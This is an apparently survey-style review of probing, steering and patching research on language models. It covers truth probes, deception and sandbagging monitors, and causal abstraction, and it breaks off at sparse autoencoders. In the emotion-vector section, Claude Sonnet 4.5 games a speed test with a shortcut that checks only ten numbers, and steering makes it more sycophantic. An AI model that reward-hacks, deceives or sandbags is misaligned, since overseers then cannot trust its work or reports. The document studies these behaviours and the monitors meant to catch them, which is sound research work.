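Poulis and colleagues also varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. At layer 25, probes trained on single facts worked well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on an easier counting task didn't help. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the longer lists that the first probe missed. With two cities, the model may compare two facts without counting.

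A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred to statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. It did much worse on sums with two operations, and a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. Truth directions thus transferred better to a very different subject than to slightly harder sums. The poor results on three operations may be due more to the model than to the probe. Under one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on new ones, so there was little for any linear probe to find. Sums with more operations also made for longer statements, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

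Starting the prompt with "Is the following correct?" also made the truth directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those found without an instruction. Directions found with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. With instructions, the probe for one-operation sums transferred almost perfectly to the city statements.

One explanation is that a model computes a more general verdict when someone asks for one. Another is that the probe reads the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to output. The verdict and the answer usually match, but a probe that reads the upcoming answer wouldn't help catch a model whose output is false.

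### One direction for each task?

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions across three benchmarks instead of varying a single kind of statement. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology questions in MMLU (a collection of exams), and TruthfulQA. They computed each benchmark's direction by averaging, over about 50 questions, the difference between a model's activations for the correct answer and those for the wrong ones. They did this in five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

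In three of the five models, the cosine between any two of these directions was between −0.16 and 0.16. The highest values in the other two were about 0.3. In the three smallest models, the TruthfulQA direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 38 to 45 percentage points, compared with picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The ARC direction raised it by only 5 to 13 points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models use separate subspaces for different kinds of correctness.

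Small cosines are weaker evidence for separate concepts than they seem. Suppose that every task's direction is the sum of a shared truth component t and a task-specific component, such as the style of that benchmark's wrong answers. If the specific components are orthogonal to t and to each other, and all have length c, the cosine between two tasks' directions is

|t|² / (|t|² + c²).

A cosine of 0.1 then means that c is three times |t|. The models could have a common truth direction that the style of each benchmark mostly hides. This explanation doesn't fit every case, since the smaller Qwen model had a cosine of −0.016 between ARC and TruthfulQA.

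Noise can also lower the cosine, because a poorly estimated direction will have a low cosine with almost any other direction. In that same Qwen model, the ARC and biology directions were nearly orthogonal, yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by about 20 points, while biology's own direction did not improve it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small set of biology questions available for finding a direction.

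The ARC direction made performance worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. A continuation can be plausible without being true, so this failure doesn't count against a general concept of truth. The direction also didn't help with free-form answers to trivia questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of five answers the model had written gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for its default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change of format, since the ARC answers were short and uniform. The large gains on TruthfulQA may come partly from differences in style between its correct and wrong answers. Comparing the direction with wording alone, as Garg did, would show how much of the gain style explains.

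Other groups have found that transfer is limited. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers that detect a model's errors generalise only between tasks that need similar skills, and took this as evidence against a universal truthfulness feature. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio et al. (2025) partly confirmed earlier results on two open models but found it hard to extend them to statements generated by language models.

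Removing correlates from a probe's training data may not be enough to make it work on new kinds of input. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) searched four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. In earlier work, correct and incorrect programs had also differed in structure and variable names, so the researchers created pairs that differed only in one small bug. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the resulting direction separated new pairs of this kind with high accuracy, but it did not transfer to ranking complete programs that models had written for the same tasks. The direction may respond to the kind of edit used to create the bugs, which is a narrower property than incorrectness.

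### Separating style, subject and dataset

When a probe fails on a new dataset, several things have usually changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate them in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. To test changes in register, or writing style, they took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each one in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand notes, and casual internet writing. They also trained probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others, and applied the MedQA probes to two other sets of exam questions.

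The study used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On new questions in the textbook style, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775.

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset: MMLU's medical questions | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The probes' performance fell only slightly between specialties, which suggests that they did not depend on the vocabulary of one field. Changes in style mattered more, especially for clinical notes, and training on a mixture of all four styles recovered part of the lost performance. The two larger models' probes also worked moderately well on 84 questions that real patients wrote, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.70.

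On MedMCQA the probes were barely better than chance. The format of the questions doesn't explain this, because 100 questions rewritten in the style of MedQA gave almost the same AUROC as the originals (0.559 and 0.561). By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers constructed the wrong answers.

Two things make this comparison less clear-cut. First, Mishra and colleagues reported the best-performing layer for each writing style but fixed the layer in advance for the new datasets. With other ways of choosing the layer, the fall for style ranges from 0.08 to 0.16, which includes the fall on MMLU. Second, the models may know fewer of the answers in MedMCQA, in which case even a faithful probe would do worse there. The fall in AUROC can therefore be interpreted only alongside the model's accuracy on the same questions.

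For the two larger models, asking the model whether the answer was correct and using its probability of "Yes" worked about as well as the probe. The probes also failed on negation again, systematically rejecting correct sentences that contained an explicit negation.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

To find out whether a probe reads the truth or the model's upcoming answer, researchers need cases where they know the model will answer incorrectly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob".

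The mistakes followed simple rules. In an addition task, a model answering as Bob accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never".

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name. The model's output matches the correct answer on these prompts, so the labels can't determine which of the two a probe learns. The two differ on Bob's prompts. The researchers compared each probe with a floor, the performance of a probe that had learned Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the performance of a probe with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts that ended in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

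A harder test resembles the situation in which people might most want such a probe. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was an AUROC of 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe reached 0.79. That is about three quarters of the gap:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76.

These results are good evidence that the probes read something other than the model's output, but they depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on familiar data as at the best layer, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's prompts. Probes trained without labels rarely followed the output, but they were less accurate overall.

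The fine-tuning in the main experiments might have made the task easier because it changed the weights only slightly, which could leave the original computation intact and add a switch near the end. But with full fine-tuning, the average share of the gap recovered fell only from 56% to 53%. The supervised probes also mostly kept working in a test on Mistral 7B with varied prompt wording.

A more serious limitation is that representing the truth was still useful for these models' tasks, because each model had to answer Alice's questions correctly and needed the correct sum to apply Bob's rule for addition. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for one trained on Alice's. A model that always gave the same wrong answer might stop computing the right one, and no probe could then recover it.

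### Probes as monitors

Developers would like to use probes to monitor deployed models, because they read activations that the model has already computed, which takes very little extra compute. But a monitor has to work on inputs that its designers never saw. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models do poorly on very long inputs and on conversations with many turns. This is perhaps not surprising, since the paper points out that language models themselves have difficulty with such inputs, and a probe can't read information that the model has lost track of.

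For other behaviours, the information is present but the probe uses the wrong part of it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. It then tested the probe on three other datasets: two about insider trading (Report and Confirm) and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

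To see where the probe went wrong, they projected each activation vector onto the top 100 principal components of the training data. They then used labels from the new datasets to search for a small set of components on which a probe would transfer well, but they still trained the probe only on the original data.

| Test dataset | Ordinary probe | Components chosen with target labels | Components chosen from descriptions |
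|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The figures are AUROCs. The search needed only 14 or 15 components on average to nearly match a probe trained on the new datasets. On the Confirm dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, so there was less room for improvement. Components that explained more variance did not transfer better, and those with the largest weights in the ordinary probe transferred no better than the full activations.

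The middle column is an upper bound, since nobody would have those labels for a new situation. For the last column, a language model described each component using the training examples at its two extremes and rated how likely the component was to generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice. This closed 78% of the gap between the first two columns for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

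These results don't establish that the model has a single deception concept that the ordinary probe missed. Only five components were selected for more than one dataset. If one concept explained the transfer everywhere, we would expect more overlap, although different components can contain some of the same information. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one training dataset.

Better test data can rule out some explanations in advance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a deception test in which the honest and deceptive examples contain the same question and answer. Only the background instructions make the answer deceptive, and the probe reads only the answer's activations. For sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong, the honest examples include many replies that agree with a user who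 is right. A probe that had learned to detect agreement would misclassify all of these.

### A missed concept, or no single concept?

When a truth probe works on some new kinds of input but not others, there are two main explanations. The model may have a general concept of truth that the probe missed, or it may have several narrower ones.

Some failures clearly come from the probe, because adding negated statements to the training data, moving to a later layer or choosing other components can fix them without any change to the model. These fixes wouldn't work if there were nothing general in the model to find. Other failures, such as those in going from two cities to five, persist at a layer where negation is no longer a problem. These fit the second explanation better, or a version of it in which the model checks different statements by different methods and never combines the results in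 one variable.

Training a probe on many tasks can help show whether the tasks share a truth direction or each have their own, provided that the probe is tested on a task left out of training. If each task had its own direction, orthogonal to all the others, the sum of these directions would still classify every training task correctly, but it would do no better than chance on a new task. According to Poulis and colleagues, Junteng Liu and others found in 2024 that probes trained on a single task transferred poorly but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar improvement in more recent work. These results support a shared component, though not one strong enough for a probe to find from any single dataset.

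The two explanations are therefore compatible. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Ying and others that models encode truth along a spectrum, from general directions to specific ones. The calculation with task-specific components shows how probes could still transfer somewhat between tasks in such a model, even if the tasks' directions are nearly orthogonal.

In some cases the model may not represent the concept that a probe is trained to predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts predicting whether a model will decline to answer a question with predicting whether its answer will be correct. The model's own computation determines whether it declines, so its activations must reflect that outcome at some point. Correctness depends on the outside world, and the model need not represent it. In the experiments, a probe for correctness was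 at most about three percentage points more accurate than a prediction from simple features of the prompt, such as the category of question.

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one kind of grammatical error usually worked on others. At the end of the sentence, probes were only about 7% more accurate on the kind of error they had trained on than on other kinds. Grammatical rules are as varied as the tasks in the truth experiments, so variety alone doesn't prevent transfer. But ungrammatical text is also unlikely, and a probe that measured only how surprising a sentence was might transfer just as widely.

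The assumption behind probing holds fairly well for simple factual statements. Probes on suitable layers carry over to new topics and to negation, and in the quirky models they usually followed the truth even when the output was false. This is evidence that the human concept of truth agrees with the model's own within that range. For counting, longer calculations and unfamiliar datasets, a label for one kind of statement often doesn't determine what the probe should read for another. In those cases, truth is a natural concept for the model only within certain kinds of statement, so a designer needs labels for each kind, including those that people find hardest to judge.

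## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe that works on new kinds of input may still read something the model never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, k, and i + j + k. The output copies the total and ignores the other two units. A probe on the i + j unit reads that sum correctly for every input, but changing the unit never changes the output.

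To find out whether a model uses a variable, researchers therefore change it while the model runs and watch what happens to the output.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose a probe uses a unit vector d to detect whether a subject is plural. For activations a, its reading a · d is 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones.

Removal replaces a with a − (a · d)d, which makes the reading 0 for every sentence. If the model uses the reading to choose between "is" and "are", it should now choose badly. Its performance on tasks unrelated to grammatical number should suffer little, and removing a random direction instead should have little effect on its choice of verb.

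Addition, or steering, replaces a with a + αd, where α sets the strength. With α = 4, the probe gives a singular subject the same reading as a plural one, and the model should start to favour "are". Subtracting the same vector from a plural subject should make the model favour "is".

Swapping, usually called patching, takes the new value from another input. If a′ is the activation vector for that input, the patched vector is a + (a′ · d − a · d)d. This gives a more specific prediction, that the model should treat the subject as plural but otherwise behave as before. Patching also keeps the probe's reading within the range that real inputs produce, whereas addition can push it far outside. The edits to the Othello board were interventions of this general kind, and their effects matched the rules of the game.

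### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's final-layer activations to test which ones it needs to predict words. For each property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with a new probe until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

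In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before anything was removed from its 768-dimensional activations. The table compares its accuracy after removing each property with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | BERT, property removed | BERT, random directions removed |
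|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

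Parts of speech clearly matter to BERT's predictions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word, removing information about broad parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect this if BERT had been using the part of speech to decide what kind of word to produce. The result for dependencies is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the predictions whichever directions are removed.

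Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. A probe finds them with over 83% accuracy, but BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed. They may be left over from earlier processing. When the target word was hidden, removing them hurt predictions most in the middle layers, although the effect was small.

Elazar and colleagues conclude more generally that a probe's accuracy does not predict how important a property is. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87), but with so few properties, even a fairly strong correlation could go undetected. Raw accuracy is also hard to compare across properties, because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for names and 11% for dependencies. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that guess,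 the correlation with the damage to BERT from removing them rises to 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers removed more directions for some properties than for others, so the case of phrase boundaries is better evidence than the correlation.

The method removes only the information that a linear probe can read, and later layers can rebuild some of it. Elazar and colleagues left the target word visible and removed information about broad parts of speech from BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time. Probes on later layers were then only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than they were without the removal.

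Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used a gentler test, measuring how much the next-word loss would change if the activations moved very slightly along a probe's directions. They compared this change with the change along random directions, and subtracted the result for probes trained on random labels. They followed 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic concepts during the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

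In the larger model, about 90% of the measurements after the first few dozen training steps were positive, so the loss was usually more sensitive along the concept's directions than expected from the controls. This is some evidence that the model uses a wide range of the concepts. But for parts of speech and several other concepts, sensitivity peaked early and then declined while the probes stayed accurate. So how easily a probe reads a concept doesn't show how much the model's predictions currently depend on it.

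### Steering with emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used addition on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They computed each emotion's vector by taking the model's average activation over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, because the vectors sometimes responded to features unrelated to emotion.

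The first test compared the vectors with the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and its choices gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities with a higher reading on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings (r = 0.71), and those with a higher "hostile" reading tended to have lower ratings (r = −0.74).

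Sofroniew and colleagues then added an emotion vector while the model processed half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, vectors whose readings better predicted the model's preferences also shifted those preferences more in the same direction when added (r = 0.85). This correlation is better evidence that the model uses what the probe reads than either the predictions or the steering effects alone.

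The vectors also affected reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task it is meant to check. In one task, the model had to write a function that would sum a list faster than was possible. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time, for example with a shortcut that checked only ten numbers in the list. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' typical length raised this to 100%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. Over a set of such tasks, raising the "desperate" vector's strength from −10% to +10% increased the rate from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, lowering the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues show, the model cheats under "desperate" steering with no sign of desperation in its text.

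Steering also made the model more sycophantic when they added "happy", "loving" or "calm", and harsher when they subtracted them.

These results are hard to explain as general disruption, because opposite interventions had opposite effects. But they don't show that each vector isolates the emotion it is named after. Stories about desperate characters probably also share urgency, high stakes and a willingness to break rules, so adding their average activation adds all of these. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds probably remain.

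They call the pattern "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether even the functions are comparable. In people, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the Claude vectors change the output without doing this. Human emotions also have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent vectors found in Claude. So the model may use these vectors even if they differ from the human concepts they are named after.

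### A thousand vectors from paired stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features*. They paired each concept with an opposite, for example genuinely pursuing a goal with reward hacking. A language model wrote 1,000 stories about each side of a pair in matched settings, which should remove some of the confounds. Each pair's vector is the difference between the average activations on its two sets of stories. The roughly two million stories cost about $500, and the researchers used them on six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

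They tested how many stories a vector needs. With only 8 stories per side, the vectors already separated new stories well, with median AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors for the same concept, made from different sets of 8 stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose above 0.9 with 128 stories per side and exceeded 0.99 with 500. A probe can therefore classify well with far fewer stories than it takes to get a stable direction. Even a stable direction may include whatever the stories consistently share besides the concept.

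To test the vectors on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 conversations and 128,000 web texts for the passages with the highest readings at each end of every vector. Another language model judged whether those passages expressed the concept. In all three model families, all 1,036 vectors had at least one confirmed example. Depending on the family, 1,025 to 1,030 vectors had at least 16, and 920 to 953 had at least 64. One example is an easy standard to meet, because the judge was given up to 128 texts for each end of a vector and some contrasts, such as formal and casual writing, are very common.

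To test steering, Scherbakov and colleagues added and subtracted 1,035 of the vectors while models answered neutral prompts. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, combining how clearly they expressed the concept with how relevant and fluent they were. At the best setting for each model, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. The researchers conclude that steering works for almost every pair. The averages suggest that the effect is real but often partial.

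### Separate components for the probe and the output

A model may represent a concept without using it to choose its next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform...". The model may detect the toxicity while predicting a harmless word such as "removed".

They traced how such detection arises in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained difference-of-means probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning (whether a question takes several steps to answer or only the recall of one fact) and truthfulness, then approximated the small network in each layer with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed most to the probe's score and which to the most likely next token. Finally, they switched off the features that appeared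 in only one of the two traces.

The table gives the average probe scores for Gemma and how often the likeliest next token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Token changed | Score without output-only features | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |
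| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |

For toxicity and sentiment, switching off the probe-only features made the score collapse without changing the next token, while switching off the output-only features changed the next token without making the score collapse. The pattern was less clear for truthfulness, where a quarter of the tokens changed, and for reasoning, where the score changed only a little.

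Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's internal concepts and its output depend on separate mechanisms. Their choice of features makes the separation look sharper than it is, because they put any feature that contributed strongly to both the probe's score and the output into a shared group. That group held between 46% and 60% of the features behind each probe's score. Switching it off lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67% of cases.

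The measure of behaviour is also narrow. The next token after a toxic quotation may depend mostly on grammar, and the model may use its representation of toxicity several words later, or only when someone asks it to write a toxic message. The toxicity result was similar in Llama. The truthfulness probe there was only 55% accurate, so we can learn little from the fact that its score barely changed.

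If the assumption behind probing is that the model uses what the probe reads, the results for toxicity and sentiment count against its simplest version, in which whatever drives the probe also drives what the model does next. They count less against the assumption if it requires only that the probe's concept agree with the model's own, because the features behind the probe's score may still carry the model's version of the concept. Truthfulness, the concept people most want a probe for, had the representation that overlapped most with the parts of the model that produce its output.

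### Testing an algorithm by swapping

Steering predicts only the general direction of a change. Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test, causal abstraction, which compares a network with an explicit algorithm.

Suppose we think a network adds x, y and z by first computing s = x + y and then s + z. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm gives 6. If we replace s with its value for the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test this, we run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations that we think hold s with those from its run on 4, 5 and 6. If the network also gives 12, and matches the algorithm for every other pair of input triples, those activations play the role of s. The unit that computes i + j in the network from the start of this section would fail the test, because the output would stay at 6.

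Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks that judge how two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread", are logically related. On the hardest version of the task, a network based on BERT was right 88% of the time, compared with 46% for an older kind of network. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm, but they revealed no such structure in the older network.

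These experiments swapped whole groups of units, but a variable may lie along a direction that runs across many units. In 2023 Geiger's group therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. This is another way to design a loss, one that scores a direction by its effects instead of by how well it matches labels. It doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction, because a direction can have the right effects for the wrong reason.

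### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is

0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

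Take x = 1 and patch in values from x′ = 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now patch instead along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The readings along this direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patched vector is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had changed the right variable.

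The direction combines a unit that varies but does not affect the output with a unit that can affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along either unit alone would not change the output. Patching along the combined direction changes the second unit according to the difference in the first, and so affects the output through a pathway that the network does not otherwise use.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should predict the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The small network in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes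 almost nothing.

Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this small network, and patching along it cut the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average. The network has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed that ineffective part from the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 units increased the preference by 8%, whereas it should have reduced the preference if the network carried the signal.

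A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the model's preference by 141%, which reversed it. The reduction was still 128% after removing the part of the direction that the later heads ignore, and patching the whole stream gave 124%. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to this direction when the model runs normally. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream, where signals cannot bypass the patch, and checking how earlier parts of the model set a direction's value and how later parts use it.

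In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also replaced the small network's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed which fact the model recalled, such as the city of a landmark. The effect vanished when they removed the ineffective part of each direction. They had fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, which makes it easier to find one that works in an unusual way.

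### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that the effects Makelov et al. describe are simply facts about how information is spread across units, and that the proposed test can reject good directions. Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the Makelov et al. paper.

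They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). This splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the direction that carries the signal.

This calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2) without scaling it to length one, which the formula for patching along a direction requires. Its length is less than half that. After scaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects its output. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test can distinguish the third unit from the supposedly illusory direction.

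Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a faithful direction may contain an ineffective part, because activations normally vary in directions that the next layer partly ignores. The distinction between faithful and illusory directions in the toy network is also somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix different components, such as the small network and the residual stream.

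The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. The disputed patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They report success rates of about 85% in their own work on Alpaca, another language model. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component that halves the model's preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

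Makelov and colleagues' patch changed the model's preference through a component that normally contributes almost nothing to the task. Getting the intended change in output therefore did not by itself show that the direction carries the signal when the model runs normally.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

Distributed alignment search looks for linear directions, so it can miss features that are not linear. Searching over all functions that translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables would remove this limit, but the test would no longer be informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted functions can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a match is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

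This is plausible because, roughly, if each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them. The map can then run the algorithm, change one of the algorithm's variables, and choose activations that make the network produce the required output. Every swap succeeds because the map computes the variable, even though the network may never have computed it.

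Hänni required features to be simple functions of activations for the same reason, and we still need that requirement when we use interventions. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy once we give up linearity. So even testing whether a model uses a concept depends on an assumption about how models store concepts, which is close to what we hoped to learn from probing.

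### Influence, redundancy and accurate probes that do nothing

A successful intervention shows that a direction can influence the output under the conditions of the test, but not that the direction is the model's own variable. The effect may come from a dormant pathway or from other features that the same vector changes, as happens when someone steers with a reading direction instead of a writing direction. The case is stronger if earlier components write to the direction in normal use and if its unedited readings predict behaviour, as those of the emotion vectors did.

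A failed intervention is also inconclusive. Suppose a model stores two copies of a yes-or-no variable, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and a later layer answers "yes" if their sum is at least 1. If the true value is "yes", setting one copy to 0 leaves the sum at 1 and the answer unchanged. A researcher who knew of only that copy would conclude that the model didn't use the variable. Makelov and colleagues mention this possibility, along with backup components that become active only when something else stops working. Removing every copy avoids the problem but also removes more unrelated information, as in the test of grammatical dependencies in BERT.

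For some purposes a probe doesn't need to affect the model, as Hänni acknowledged in the post that stated the bet. A thermometer can detect a fever even though changing its reading doesn't cure the patient. Likewise, a probe could detect whether a model represents a statement as false by reading a copy of that information that the model doesn't use, as long as the copy is accurate.

It is hard to know whether an unused copy of a variable will stay accurate. Errors in a variable the model uses tend to harm its predictions, so training tends to correct them. But further training could change the layers that feed an unused copy without making the model's predictions worse, and the probe's readings would then no longer match the variable the model uses.

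## Maps of activations made without choosing a concept first

Nearly all the probes described so far began with a concept someone had chosen, such as truth or the owner of a disc. This assumes that the model has a single representation that matches the concept. Researchers can avoid this assumption by splitting activations into parts without labels, then working out what each part means. If the parts differ from human concepts in number or shape, a probe for one concept may be detecting several representations mixed together or only part of one.

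### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few parts at a time. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, then turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(xA + b)

x̂ = zD + c

Training adjusts the matrices A and D and the vectors b and c. The function σ sets every entry of z below a learned threshold to zero. The loss is

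‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in z),

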